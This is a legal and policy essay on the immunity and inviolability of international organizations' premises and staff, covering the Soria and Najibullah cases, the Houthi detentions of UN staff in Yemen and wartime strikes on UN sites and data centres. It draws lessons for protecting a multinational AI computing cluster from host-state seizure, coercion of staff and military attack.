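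In 1978 the junta issued an amnesty that courts used to block investigations of abuses committed since the coup. It excluded the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister whom the DINA had killed with a car bomb in Washington two months after Soria's death. Amnesty International's *The Case of Carmelo Soria* (1995) attributes the exclusion largely to the case's effect on relations with another country. The amnesty did not exclude Soria's murder, although it concerned both Spain and the UN, probably because the junta feared the United States much more. Pedro Espinoza, the DINA's head of operations, was among those convicted of Letelier's murder in 1993 and of Soria's in 2023.

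Chile returned to elected government in 1990, but the courts were slow to act on Soria's murder. They had to decide whether the amnesty could override a 1973 convention that requires states to punish serious crimes against diplomats and other internationally protected people. Chile published that convention as law in March 1977, after the murder but before the amnesty. Chile's foreign minister, urged by the Spanish government, asked the Supreme Court to assign one of its own judges to the case, according to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional's *Acusación Constitucional* (2021). That judge applied the amnesty. The Supreme Court reopened the case, and in May 1995 it charged a retired colonel with the murder and a retired sergeant as his accomplice. In June 1996 another Supreme Court judge again closed the case under the amnesty, and a chamber of the court upheld the decision in August.

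The judges gave two main reasons. They doubted that Soria had been a senior permanent official of ECLAC, which he had to be for the convention to apply. Yet ECLAC had certified his position, its deputy head had testified to it, and the foreign ministry had confirmed that he had diplomatic privileges. They also held that the duty to punish applies only once a court has established guilt. This second reason is circular, because an amnesty that closes a case before trial prevents any court from establishing guilt. In *The 1978 Amnesty Law and International Treaties*, the family's lawyer, Insunza Bascuñan (1998), set out the judges' reasoning and noted that the court's own prosecutor had advised against the amnesty.

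Eleven members of parliament tried to impeach four of the judges for neglecting their duties. Opponents replied that parliament should not punish judges for their interpretation of the law. One opponent, Rubén Gajardo, also thought Soria's status was debatable, because the case file contained only later certificates and no official document from the time. The impeachment failed by 73 votes to 32.

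Gajardo's point was a weak reason to reject the UN's account of its employee, but it suggests a simple precaution. An organization can give the host a dated staff list every year and keep copies abroad, so that a later government or court cannot easily deny who worked there.

In 1999 the Inter-American Commission found that Chile had violated the 1973 convention and the right of Soria's family to justice. Under a settlement that the Commission published in 2003, the government declared that Soria had been a senior international official, offered his family 1.5 million dollars through the UN Secretary-General, and promised to ask the courts to reopen the case. In 2015 the Supreme Court's criminal chamber charged 15 former DINA agents, according to Mediabanco. In August 2023 it convicted six former DINA agents and two former army officers. One of the officers had been a military prosecutor,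 Radio Nuevo Mundo (2023) reported. ECLAC (2023) welcomed the verdict, which came 47 years after the murder.

Amnesty International thought in 1995 that pressure from the UN and Spain had been crucial in keeping the case open. Foreign ministries respond to such pressure because they manage the country's foreign relations, but judges don't have to, as ESO also found.

### Najibullah in the UN compound

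Najibullah led Afghanistan's communist government and stayed in power for three years after Soviet troops left in 1989. As rebel forces closed in on Kabul in April 1992, a UN envoy persuaded him to resign. The UN sent cars to take him to the airport on 16 April, but soldiers once loyal to him turned him back (The Independent, 1996). He took refuge in a UN compound in Kabul. His daughter Muska Najibullah (2021), in *My father was brutally killed by the Taliban*, writes that her uncle lived there with him.

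For more than four years the UN tried and failed to get Najibullah safe passage out of Afghanistan. According to The Independent, President Burhanuddin Rabbani's government did not arrest him because he was officially under UN protection. The government had an obvious reason to respect that protection, because it held Afghanistan's seat at the UN and depended on foreign recognition while rival factions fought it for the capital. Another Independent report suggests a less flattering reason, describing Najibullah as a guest whom "no one could agree what to do with". Either way, the government could keep him confined without breaking into the compound.

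Afghan guards watched the building. A journalist who listened to their radio messages on the night the Taliban arrived describes them in RealClearHistory's *Taliban's Bloody Conquest of Kabul* (2016). Shortly after one in the morning on 27 September 1996, the guards told their Western superiors, who were staying elsewhere in the city, that people at the gates were demanding to see the "special guest", Najibullah. The guards could not stop an army that had just taken the capital. The Taliban took Najibullah away, soon returned for his brother, killed both men and hung their bodies in public.

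Afghanistan had joined the UN's 1946 Convention decades earlier, so the compound was inviolable. The Taliban could not excuse themselves by arguing that they were not yet the government that night, because under the usual rules on state responsibility, the acts of an insurgent movement that becomes the new government count as acts of the state. As with embassies, the compound would have been inviolable even if the UN had been wrong to shelter Najibullah.

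The Security Council responded with a presidential statement expressing dismay at the violation of the UN's premises and the killing. The UN did not give the Taliban Afghanistan's seat, and only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognized them as the government. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the killing, since other governments also objected to the Taliban's treatment of women and to the continuing war. The Council imposed sanctions in 1999 because the Taliban were sheltering Osama bin Laden.

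### What a regime might lose

One reading of these cases is that inviolability restrains new rulers because they want recognition, loans and trade. Chile's junta needed foreign credit to repair an economy in crisis, and raiding an embassy would have angered the governments whose help it wanted. If so, a ruler who has just seized power might even be more careful than an established one, who already has diplomatic relations and access to credit.

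The other reading is that a regime weighs those benefits against the value of the person or asset inside. The Taliban hated Najibullah and saw him as a possible rallying point for opponents, so killing him mattered more to them than the UN's approval. They still cared about recognition, since they later asked for Afghanistan's seat at the UN.

The two readings are compatible, and the second is more useful because it explains both Chile's restraint and its exception. The junta could tolerate refugees who were leaving anyway, but its agents killed Soria when they could do so away from UN premises and hoped to conceal it. Kabul allows an unusually direct comparison because the man, the building and the treaty were the same under Rabbani and the Taliban. But the two regimes differed in ideology and military strength, so their desire for recognition may not explain the different outcomes.

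Recognition and loans take months to arrive, but the Taliban's fighters were at the gate on the first night and may have acted before any of their leaders had weighed the diplomatic consequences. A unit commander in a coup may also not expect ever to benefit from a foreign loan.

### A site that helps a faction hold power

The junta in Santiago left telescopes and economists alone, but that should give the owners of a shared AI cluster little reassurance. A faction trying to hold power might badly want a cluster that could process intercepted messages, break into opponents' computers or flood the country with propaganda. Plotters commonly try to seize broadcasters and telephone exchanges in the first hours of a coup, and they might try to seize such a cluster too. The Taliban's decision in Kabul is therefore the closer comparison, although they wanted to remove a threat, not to use an asset.

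That difference helps the owners in one respect. The Taliban needed only minutes to kill a man, but soldiers who captured a cluster would still have to run it. If the other owners could lock the machines from abroad, the seizure would be much less useful to the captors in the days when it mattered most.

The threat could also come from a government that already has recognition. Tinoco justified his coup by accusing the president of seeking re-election in breach of the constitution. A president who sought re-election that way today might keep his country's embassies, loans and UN seat for some time, so the fear of losing recognition would restrain him less than it restrains a junta. He might not have to send soldiers to the cluster if the host already had a share of its computing time. The owners' agreement could suspend that share while power in the host state was in dispute, but the owners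 would have to agree on who decides that a dispute exists, and that decision would probably have to be made within hours and against the host's objections.

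## Sanaa and the limits of staff immunity

The Houthi movement, which has controlled Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014, was holding about 70 UN employees in November 2026. The Houthis have announced arrests, broadcast confessions and sent UN staff to court, whereas Chile's secret police tried to hide their killing of Carmelo Soria. The detainees are Yemenis, and treaties give staff who are citizens of the host country much less protection than the building they work in.

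### Official acts and private ones

Most staff have functional immunity, which covers only what they say and do in their official capacity. Suppose a technician runs a cooling system for the IAEA in Vienna. If the system leaks and ruins a supplier's goods, an Austrian court cannot hear a case against him over how he ran it unless the Agency waives his immunity. But if he steals a neighbour's bicycle, the police can arrest him at home. Under section 38 of the IAEA's agreement with Austria, his immunity for official acts continues after he leaves the job.

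Immunity is harder to judge when a technician knocks down a cyclist on his way to an urgent repair, because he is arguably working. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) avoids this question by excluding traffic offences, and damage caused by an official's own car, from the immunity.

Senior officials have more protection. Section 39 of the IAEA's agreement gives the Director General the immunities of an ambassador, and gives staff at or above a senior professional grade (P-5) the immunities of other diplomats. System administrators, who know the passwords, are often well below that grade. The same section lets the Director General add other categories of staff because of their responsibilities, if Austria agrees. The owners of an AI cluster could use such a clause to cover system administrators, but it would protect citizens of the host country less, since diplomatic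 law usually gives them immunity only for official acts.

### Who decides what counts as official

The host and the organization may disagree about whether an act was official. Long before the UNRWA case, the UN obtained two opinions relevant to such disputes, one in 1989 on its expert in Romania and one in 1999 on its expert in Malaysia.

In 1985 a UN human rights body asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert, to write a report on human rights and young people. He did not come to Geneva to present it in 1987. Romania told the UN that he was ill, but Mazilu wrote that the authorities would not let him travel. Romania then argued that the 1946 Convention protects an expert only in the countries he visits for the UN, not at home. In December 1989 the International Court of Justice unanimously rejected this argument. It held that an expert has immunities for the whole of his mission, whether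 or not he travels, and can rely on them against his own government unless that government has made a valid reservation to that part of the Convention. The opinion came more than two years after the session he missed, and a revolution overthrew the Romanian government a week later, so we don't know whether that government would have complied.

Param Cumaraswamy was a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN as an expert on the independence of judges. After he discussed Malaysian court cases in a magazine interview in 1995, several companies sued him for defamation. The UN Secretary-General found that he had been speaking in his official capacity. Malaysia's foreign minister certified to the trial court that Cumaraswamy was immune for words spoken in the course of his mission, but left out the Secretary-General's finding that the interview was covered. The court let the case go on.

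Under the 1999 opinion, a national court needs the most compelling reasons to set aside the Secretary-General's finding, a test the Court later extended to UNRWA's premises. The judges added that Malaysia should have told its courts about the finding, and that the courts should have decided the question of immunity first. This protection is strong, but it works only if the Secretary-General knows what the accusation is and can examine the facts.

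In Vienna, the Director General's view does not have the same weight, because arbitrators settle any dispute over abuse that consultations do not.

### The host's own citizens

The host keeps more power over its own nationals than over foreign staff:

| | IAEA in Austria | CERN in Switzerland (1955) | CERN Protocol (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for official acts | Yes, since a change in 1970 | Yes | Yes, and a state may not withhold it |
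| National service | Exempt only if on a list that the government approves | Exempt only if on a short list agreed with the government | No exemption for anyone |
| The help diplomats get to leave in a crisis | Only as far as Austria accepts that international law requires it | Foreign staff only | A state may withhold it |

If the Austrian army calls up an official who is not on the list, the government must grant any deferment the Agency needs to avoid interrupting its essential work. CERN's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne* (1955) only lets the Director-General ask for one. A host could therefore lawfully conscript an organization's engineer during a mobilization. Article 12 of the Protocol also lets a state refuse diplomatic status to a Director-General who is its citizen.

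These limits are understandable, since governments don't want citizens to avoid military service by working in a laboratory. The Protocol also applies them to permanent residents, so they may cover a foreigner who already lived in the country when the organization hired him.

### The arrests in Yemen

The Houthis, also called Ansar Allah, control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the north. The internationally recognized government is based in Aden, in the south. UN agencies work in Houthi territory because millions of people there need food and medical care.

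In 2021 and 2023 the Houthis arrested four Yemeni staff of the UN's human rights office and UNESCO. Starting on 31 May 2024, they detained 13 UN staff and at least 50 people from other organizations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). They accused the detainees of belonging to an "American-Israeli spy network" (Arab News, *Security Council condemns death of UN rights worker in Houthi jail*).

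The Houthis detained UN staff in waves. Human Rights Watch (2026), which interviewed 36 people, found that the Houthis detained at least eight UN staff on 23–25 January 2025, just after President Trump ordered the United States to designate the movement a terrorist organization again. On 28 August an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister and several other ministers. Three days later the Houthis raided UN offices and detained at least 19 more UN staff. The timing suggests that the Houthis' conflicts with the United States and Israel drove the arrests more than anything the employees had done.

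The Office of the UN Special Envoy for Yemen counted 23 UN personnel in detention before the August raids. The United Nations counted 59 by 9 December, and by February 2026 there were 73, all Yemenis.

The Houthis also entered UN premises. On 3 August 2024 they sent what they called a delegation to the human rights office in Sanaa and took it over (UN News' *UN rights chief condemns storming of his office in Yemen’s capital* (2024)). In the raids of August 2025 they forced their way into the World Food Programme's premises and seized UN property, according to Arab News' *Yemen’s Houthi-run Foreign Ministry says UN should not shield espionage activities*. On 18 October 2025 armed men entered the compound where many foreign staff lived, reportedly at gunpoint, confined people to their rooms and held 15 foreign and five Yemeni staff (Global Issues' *Yemen* (2025)). According to L'Orient Today,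 the UN soon announced that the Houthi forces had left, the five Yemenis were free and the foreigners could move freely inside the compound. Dozens of other Yemeni employees remained in prison.

### "These immunities do not protect espionage"

After the August raids, the Houthi foreign ministry said it respected the 1946 Convention, but that UN immunities "do not protect espionage activities or those who engage in them" (The National's *Houthis accuse UN of using legal immunity to shield spies* (2025)). In principle this is right, since spying for Israel is not an official function of a food agency.

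The Houthis should have taken their evidence to the UN before deciding that the acts were spying, as Israel should have done in its dispute with UNRWA. UN News (2025) reported that the three UN employees whom the Houthis sent to a special criminal court in December 2025 faced charges over their official duties. If so, functional immunity covers the conduct they were charged with.

The public evidence is also very poor. It includes letters in which employers, including the US embassy, recommended the detainees for jobs and visas, according to Human Rights Watch. The group could not verify the letters, but they did not appear to show spying. It knew of no detainee who had seen a lawyer, and it has documented the Houthis' use of torture to obtain confessions.

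Maysaa Shuja'aldeen of the Sanaa Center for Strategic Studies told Arab News that some Houthi leaders, including Abdulmalik al-Houthi, truly believe that aid workers are spies, because they cannot see why else foreigners would pay to feed Yemenis (Arab News' *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen’s humanitarian lifeline*). If she is right, the UN's procedure would not have satisfied them, because it leaves the decision to the organization they suspect. Such suspicion would arise more easily around an AI cluster, whose work would be secret and could include intelligence analysis for its foreign owners.

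### The UN's response and the position in late 2026

The UN condemned the arrests and negotiated with the Houthis. It suspended its work in Saada, a northern governorate, and its human rights office stopped operating in all Houthi-controlled areas. Withholding aid is the UN's main means of pressure, but it hurts hungry civilians first. The number of aid groups working in Saada fell from 15 in July 2024 to two a year later, partly because of US funding cuts and the Houthis' terrorist designation.

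A case against Yemen before the International Court of Justice would also be of little use, because the government that represents Yemen abroad has condemned the detentions and cannot end them.

War resumed in July 2026, after four years of relative calm, according to The Straits Times' *UN demands probe into death of its employee in Houthi custody*. On 23 August the Houthis sent at least six more detainees, including a UN employee and a UN consultant, to their special prosecutors (Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026)). They released two UN employees in October.

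At the end of that month the UN announced that Mohammed al-Shami, who worked for its human rights office, had died in custody. He was the second UN employee to do so, after a World Food Programme worker in February 2025. The UN had received no proof that he was alive since his arrest in June 2024. His family understood that he had died about a month before they were told, but Arab News reported that he had been dead for a year and a half. In November the UN spokesman demanded access to the detainees and an independent investigation, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026).

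In a non-binding press statement on 1 December, the Security Council's members demanded the release of all the detainees (Xinhua, *UN Security Council condemns death of staffer in Houthi detention*, 2026). A UN spokesman had admitted the month before that appeals to the Council and to influential countries had not brought "the results we needed" (Yeni Şafak, *UN condemns Houthi video of detained staff 'forced statement'*).

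Critics accuse the UN of being too lenient and of treating local staff differently from foreigners (The New Arab's *UN faces criticism after Yemeni employee dies in Houthi custody*). The UN has insisted that Yemeni staff have the same immunity for official acts as other staff. But it could move a foreign official out of danger much more easily than a Yemeni one, and Human Rights Watch heard that the Houthis had made many Yemeni employees sign pledges not to leave the area.

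### Getting in through the staff

The Houthi takeover of the UN human rights office in August 2024 shows how a host can get into a building through the people who work there. The Houthis had already arrested eight of the office's employees when their delegation made the remaining Yemeni staff hand over documents, vehicles and the keys. This was not consent, since the staff acted under duress and had no authority to admit officials anyway. But after their colleagues' arrests, refusing would have taken great courage.

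The Houthis were also willing to use force, so they did not need the keys. Pressure on staff would be more useful to a government that wanted to appear to obey its treaty. It could threaten a system administrator with a tax investigation, or hint that his sister might lose her job at a ministry. No official would enter the premises and no court would hear a case, so neither inviolability nor functional immunity would apply in any obvious way. The employee would have good reason to keep quiet, and the organization might never find out. At an AI cluster, a single employee with enough access could copy the model weights under such pressure.

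### Rotation, foreign staff and divided access

One response is to fill the most sensitive posts with foreigners. The long-term detainees in Yemen are all Yemenis, which suggests that a foreign passport offers some protection, probably because another government would react to the arrest. Foreign staff are also exempt from the host's national service, and their parents and siblings usually live outside the host country.

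An aid agency cannot run a large operation with only foreign staff, because it needs people who speak the language and know the villages. An AI cluster could more easily reserve its sensitive posts for foreigners, since few people need access to the weights. But foreigners cost more, and the host, which may have paid the largest share, would resent a rule that kept its own citizens out of the best jobs. The rule would also replace pressure from the host with pressure from other governments, because a Japanese administrator has relatives whom the Japanese government can reach. If the cluster had sites in several countries, it could bar each member's citizens from sensitive posts only at sites in their own country.

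Rotation limits how long anyone holds the keys and how deeply foreign staff settle in the host country. It does little to protect local staff, who go on living there after they leave the post. The detainees in Yemen include five former UN employees. Frequent rotation also removes experienced staff, which matters in a plant where some faults take years to understand.

Divided access protects the weights better. The system could require two or three people to approve any copying, with at least one of them in another member's territory, so that arresting everyone on the site would not be enough to copy them. This might delay an urgent repair if the person abroad were asleep or a cable failed, and engineers who are short of time tend to find ways round such rules. Maintenance staff would still need physical access to the machines, so the owners would also have to encrypt whatever those staff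 could carry away.

Divided access protects the staff only if the host knows about it and believes it. An interrogator who thinks a technician is hiding a password may keep hurting him for something he cannot provide. The owners should explain the arrangement to the host's security services before the cluster opens, and show them that nobody on the site can release the weights alone. They could also require the host to report any arrest of staff within a day and to allow visits. The owners, for their part, could promise to take in local employees and their families who have to leave. A government like the Houthis' would ignore the duty to report arrests, but the owners could keep their promise without the host's cooperation if the employees can still reach the border.

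## International facilities in war

The Houthis stepped up their arrests of UN staff when they came under foreign attack, and war can also put an organization's buildings at risk. The host may want to use the site for its war effort, and the host's enemy may want to destroy the site. A headquarters agreement restrains only the host, because the enemy is not a party to it.

### What a host may do in its own war

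Embassies have an explicit rule for wartime. Article 45 of the 1961 Vienna Convention protects an embassy after a break in relations, "even in case of armed conflict". The host state can send the enemy's diplomats home, but it may not use their embassy as a barracks.

The IAEA's agreement with Austria and CERN's with Switzerland have no comparable clause, though Article 22 of CERN's agreement refers to "all circumstances" when it gives the purpose of the immunities. An older treaty does, the one by which seven governments, including Switzerland's, set up the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks in Basel, in 1930. The bank's charter makes its property and deposits "immune in time of peace and in time of war" from measures such as expropriation, requisition and seizure. Switzerland stayed neutral in the Second World War, so it has never had to honor this clause while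 at war.

Governments at war want computing power. After Ukrainian drones hit several Russian data centres in October 2026, President Vladimir Putin ordered private operators to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for possible government use. According to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026), operators have 10 days to set the capacity aside and must hand it over within 24 hours of an instruction. Section 3 of the UN's 1946 Convention would forbid a host state from applying such a decree to UN machines, but the host might argue that the war had suspended its treaty obligations.

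In 2011 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, adopted articles on how armed conflict affects treaties. Under these articles, armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. If the treaty has no rule of its own, whether it continues depends on its subject and purpose, the number of parties, and the scale and length of the conflict. An annex lists types of treaty that normally continue, including the founding treaties of international organizations and treaties on diplomatic relations.

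Headquarters agreements are not on that list. The 2011 articles also cover only relations between states, and one party to a headquarters agreement is an organization. An organization would therefore have to argue by analogy. The analogy is a good one, because a founding treaty that continued in wartime would achieve little if the host could take over the headquarters.

The articles also require a state that wants to suspend a treaty because of a war to notify the other parties, which may object. An aggressor state may not suspend a treaty if it would benefit from doing so. A state defending itself may suspend obligations incompatible with its self-defence, which is probably the best argument available to a host under attack. The host would have to show that the agreement obstructed its defence, not merely that the organization's machines would be useful.

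A host could instead admit the breach and plead necessity. Article 25 of the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allows this only under strict conditions:

- The breach is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- The breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community.
- The obligation itself does not exclude the plea.
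- The state did not contribute to the emergency.

Hungary failed to meet these conditions in a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube. It had stopped work on them in 1989 because it feared environmental damage. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found that the danger was uncertain, that Hungary had other ways to deal with it, and that Hungary had helped cause the situation.

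A government that requisitioned an AI cluster would find it just as hard to show that it had no other source of computing power. A plea of necessity would be stronger for a brief entry to stop a cyberattack being run from inside the site. Even a successful plea excuses the breach only while the emergency lasts, and the host may still owe compensation. A clause like the Basel bank's would help the owners, because they could argue that a promise made for wartime excludes the plea. A host with a security clause like Switzerland's could enter as a precaution without relying on necessity.

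### When an enemy may attack

The law of armed conflict treats an organization's building as a civilian object, like a school or a bakery, until it becomes a military objective. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for that change:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
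2. Its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but the same test binds them as customary law, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains. On the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military objective must treat it as civilian. Even when the target is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and may not attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

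A few facilities have stronger protection:

| Rule | What it protects | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Article 56 of Additional Protocol I | Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses | For a power station, only if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support |
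| Convention on the Safety of United Nations and Associated Personnel (1994) | Staff, equipment and premises of UN peace operations, and of other UN operations that the Security Council or General Assembly has declared exceptionally risky | When the Security Council has authorized enforcement action and UN personnel fight in it as combatants |
| Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty | Peacekeeping and humanitarian missions, since a deliberate attack on them is a war crime | When they lose the protection that civilians have |

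None of these rules would cover a shared AI cluster. Article 56 probably does not cover ITER either, because the reactor will not generate electricity.

Inviolability gives extra protection only against states that have promised to respect it. Nearly every state has joined the 1946 Convention, so the UN can invoke section 3 against almost any army. CERN could not invoke its agreement with Switzerland against a country at war with Switzerland. The owners of an AI cluster would be in CERN's position unless the attacker were an owner and the founding treaty obliged it to leave the site alone.

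### UN buildings in Gaza

The UN has held two major inquiries into damage to its buildings in Gaza. The Secretary-General appointed both as boards of inquiry, which establish facts but do not rule on legal liability.

The first board, led by Ian Martin, examined nine incidents from the Israeli offensive of December 2008 and January 2009. It held Israeli forces responsible for most of them and found varying degrees of negligence or recklessness. On 15 January, for example, Israeli shells containing white phosphorus set fire to UNRWA's main compound and destroyed a warehouse of aid, although UN staff had repeatedly telephoned the army asking it to stop firing. The board blamed a Palestinian rocket, most likely fired by Hamas, for damage to another warehouse. It also took the view that military needs do not override the inviolability of UN premises.

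Israel rejected the report as biased, but paid the UN $10.5 million in January 2010. The UN then considered the financial claims settled. The money covered the UN's own losses, not those of Palestinian families whose relatives had died in or near its schools.

Patrick Cammaert, a retired Dutch general, led the second board, which reported in 2015 on ten incidents from the previous summer's war. It attributed seven strikes to Israeli forces, all on or near UNRWA schools serving as shelters. The strikes killed at least 44 people and injured at least 227. In the other three incidents, Palestinian armed groups had hidden weapons in vacant UNRWA schools, and the board thought the groups had probably fired from two of the schools. Israel does not appear to have paid compensation comparable to its 2010 payment.

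The two bodies of law can give different answers about those three schools. Under Article 52, a school where fighters store rockets can become a military objective. The 1946 Convention contains no such exception, and the ICJ's 2025 opinion on UNRWA treats it as binding during armed conflict. To comply with both, an army would have to ask the UN to clear the building before attacking it. A commander whose troops are under fire from a school is unlikely to do so and would argue that the law written for war should prevail.

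### Peacekeepers in Lebanon

UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, had posts along the border when Israeli ground troops crossed it in October 2024. On 10 October an Israeli tank fired at a watchtower at the force's headquarters in Naqoura and injured two Indonesian peacekeepers. Three days later, two tanks broke through the main gate of a post near Ramyah and stayed for about 45 minutes. Israel said a tank evacuating wounded soldiers under fire had backed into the post.

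Netanyahu asked the UN to withdraw the peacekeepers, saying they were providing a human shield for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. The UN refused. Hezbollah also endangered the force. At the end of October a rocket injured eight Austrians at UNIFIL's headquarters, and UNIFIL thought Hezbollah or an allied group had probably fired it.

Section 3 has no exception for retreating tanks, but Israel's account of the Ramyah entry, if true, might support a plea of necessity. Deliberately firing at a watchtower would be much more serious because it could be a war crime. However, neither Israel nor Lebanon belongs to the ICC, so the court could not normally try anyone for it.

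The peacekeepers stayed despite these attacks, but in August 2025 the Security Council, under pressure from the United States, extended their mandate for a final time, to 31 December 2026. UNIFIL had about 10,000 armed soldiers in 2024, far more guards than any computing site could employ, but it could not keep a tank out of one of its posts.

### IAEA experts at Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. IAEA experts arrived that September and have remained in rotating teams. They have immunity for their official acts, but the plant is not an IAEA site, so the agency's Director General has no power to keep soldiers out. The plant belonged to Ukraine's state nuclear company when it was captured. Russia has since declared it Russian property, a claim that Ukraine and most other states reject.

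Article 56 applies to the plant, and Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol. The plant has not supplied the grid since September 2022, so neither side could claim that its electricity was supporting an army. Under Article 56, the parties are also to avoid placing military objectives near such plants, except weapons needed to defend them. The Russian military vehicles that the experts saw in the turbine halls are hard to reconcile with this rule.

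Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, first tried to negotiate a protection zone around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. When that failed, he gave the Security Council five principles in May 2023, starting with a ban on attacking the plant or firing from it. Neither Russia nor Ukraine signed an agreement to observe them. In April 2024 drones hit the site, including the dome over one of the reactors, and in December a drone badly damaged an IAEA vehicle on its way to the plant. Each government blamed the other. In September 2025 the plant lost all external power and relied on diesel generators to cool its reactors for a month.

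The IAEA experts at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant have been more useful as witnesses than as protection. In 2023 they reported mines between the plant's fences, and they have also reported when the Russian operators kept them out of certain areas. Without them, governments would have had only Russian and Ukrainian claims about the state of the reactors. Resident experts could do a similar job at an AI cluster if an enemy accused the host of using it for military purposes.

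### The data centre strikes of 2026

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. Four days later, US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran.

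By September Amazon had concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the damaged sites in the Gulf, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers recovered by using copies stored elsewhere.

That month Russia began striking data centres in Kyiv. The Ukrainian government said about 100,000 households had lost service (Flora, *Data center, non solo energia e acqua*, 2026). In October Ukraine hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and one that Sberbank, its largest bank, was building. Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace, were at the sites. On 19 October a Russian missile destroyed a data centre in Ukraine, and its owner, Datagroup, said it could not resume operations there (The New Voice of Ukraine,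 *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026). On 2 December Russian drones hit another in Dnipro.

Iran's legal case was weak. Its state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Gulf sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker must identify a military objective before firing at it. There was no public evidence that any army was using the sites. Just Security notes that US forces use Amazon's cloud, but that American rules normally keep defence data in the United States or on US bases. Vincent Boulanin, an expert on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful.

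*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) calls the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. It says the US and Israeli strikes in Tehran risked being indiscriminate, although too little information was available to be certain. Just Security reaches no verdict, because the answer depends on facts about how the sites were used that are not public.

Russia and Ukraine each claim that the other's army relies on the data centres. The Russian defence ministry said the site in Dnipro helped the Ukrainian army process intelligence and satellite images, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026) makes a similar claim about the Russian sites, which it says coordinate military supplies. Neither offers evidence that outsiders could check.

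Some of the reasons reported for the Ukrainian strikes would not justify an attack. Russi's *Data Center Strikes* quotes an unnamed senior official familiar with the operation, who said the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that "both sides can play in this game". But Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so the earlier Russian strikes did not make Yandex a lawful target. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the strikes had made social networks less toxic by disrupting Russian bots, but independent researchers found no evidence that they had directly disrupted disinformation campaigns. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict, said that hosting bots or propaganda does not by itself make a data centre a lawful target (UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*).

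### A computing site that also serves an army

Suppose ten governments own an AI cluster and the host uses its share to analyse satellite images for its army. In a war, the host's enemy would have a good argument that the cluster was a military objective, because the analysis contributes to military action and destroying the machines would interrupt it. According to Just Security, the prevailing view is that military use makes the whole building a target, even if most of it serves civilians. On that view, the other nine owners' harmless research would not protect the building.

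Lawyers disagree about how much that research would count when an attacker weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as one target and do not count damage to its civilian parts, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that a strike on a mixed data centre may be indiscriminate because a drone cannot pick out the military servers. Their view would give a shared cluster the most protection. But it would also let an army protect its computing by moving it into civilian buildings, and few governments at war would let an enemy do that.

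The cluster becomes a target if engineers are retraining a military model there during the war. Having trained the model before the war is not enough if the cluster no longer has any part in running or updating it. A contract with a defence ministry is not enough either, because the building itself must serve the military or be about to do so.

The attacker has to judge all this from outside. Secrecy about the cluster's work might help its owners legally, because the attacker should treat a doubtful site as civilian, but it also makes a false accusation easier to believe. The owners could ban military work in their founding treaty and let inspectors from countries outside the conflict confirm compliance. If some members insisted on military work, they could do it in a separate building some distance away. Moffet and Travers think states already have a duty to separate military from civilian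 data centres, while Just Security describes it as a duty to take whatever steps are feasible.

Putting the cluster in a neutral country would not remove the danger. UNIDIR warns that an army's cloud services may run on machines in neutral states, and that its enemy may feel compelled to strike them there. If one owner went to war and kept using its share of the cluster for its army, its enemy could attack the neutral host. The owners could agree to suspend any member's military use as soon as it entered a war, but that is when the member would be most reluctant to accept a suspension.

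Spare capacity abroad limits the damage from an attack better than any of these rules do. MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company, lost its Kyiv data centre to a Russian strike on 23 September 2026. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in a *Scientific American* article translated by Interfax-Ukraine. A large AI training run would be harder to move, since few other sites would have enough free chips. The cluster's operators could keep copies of the model weights abroad, but each copy would increase the risk of theft.

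## Data centres protected by treaty in Luxembourg

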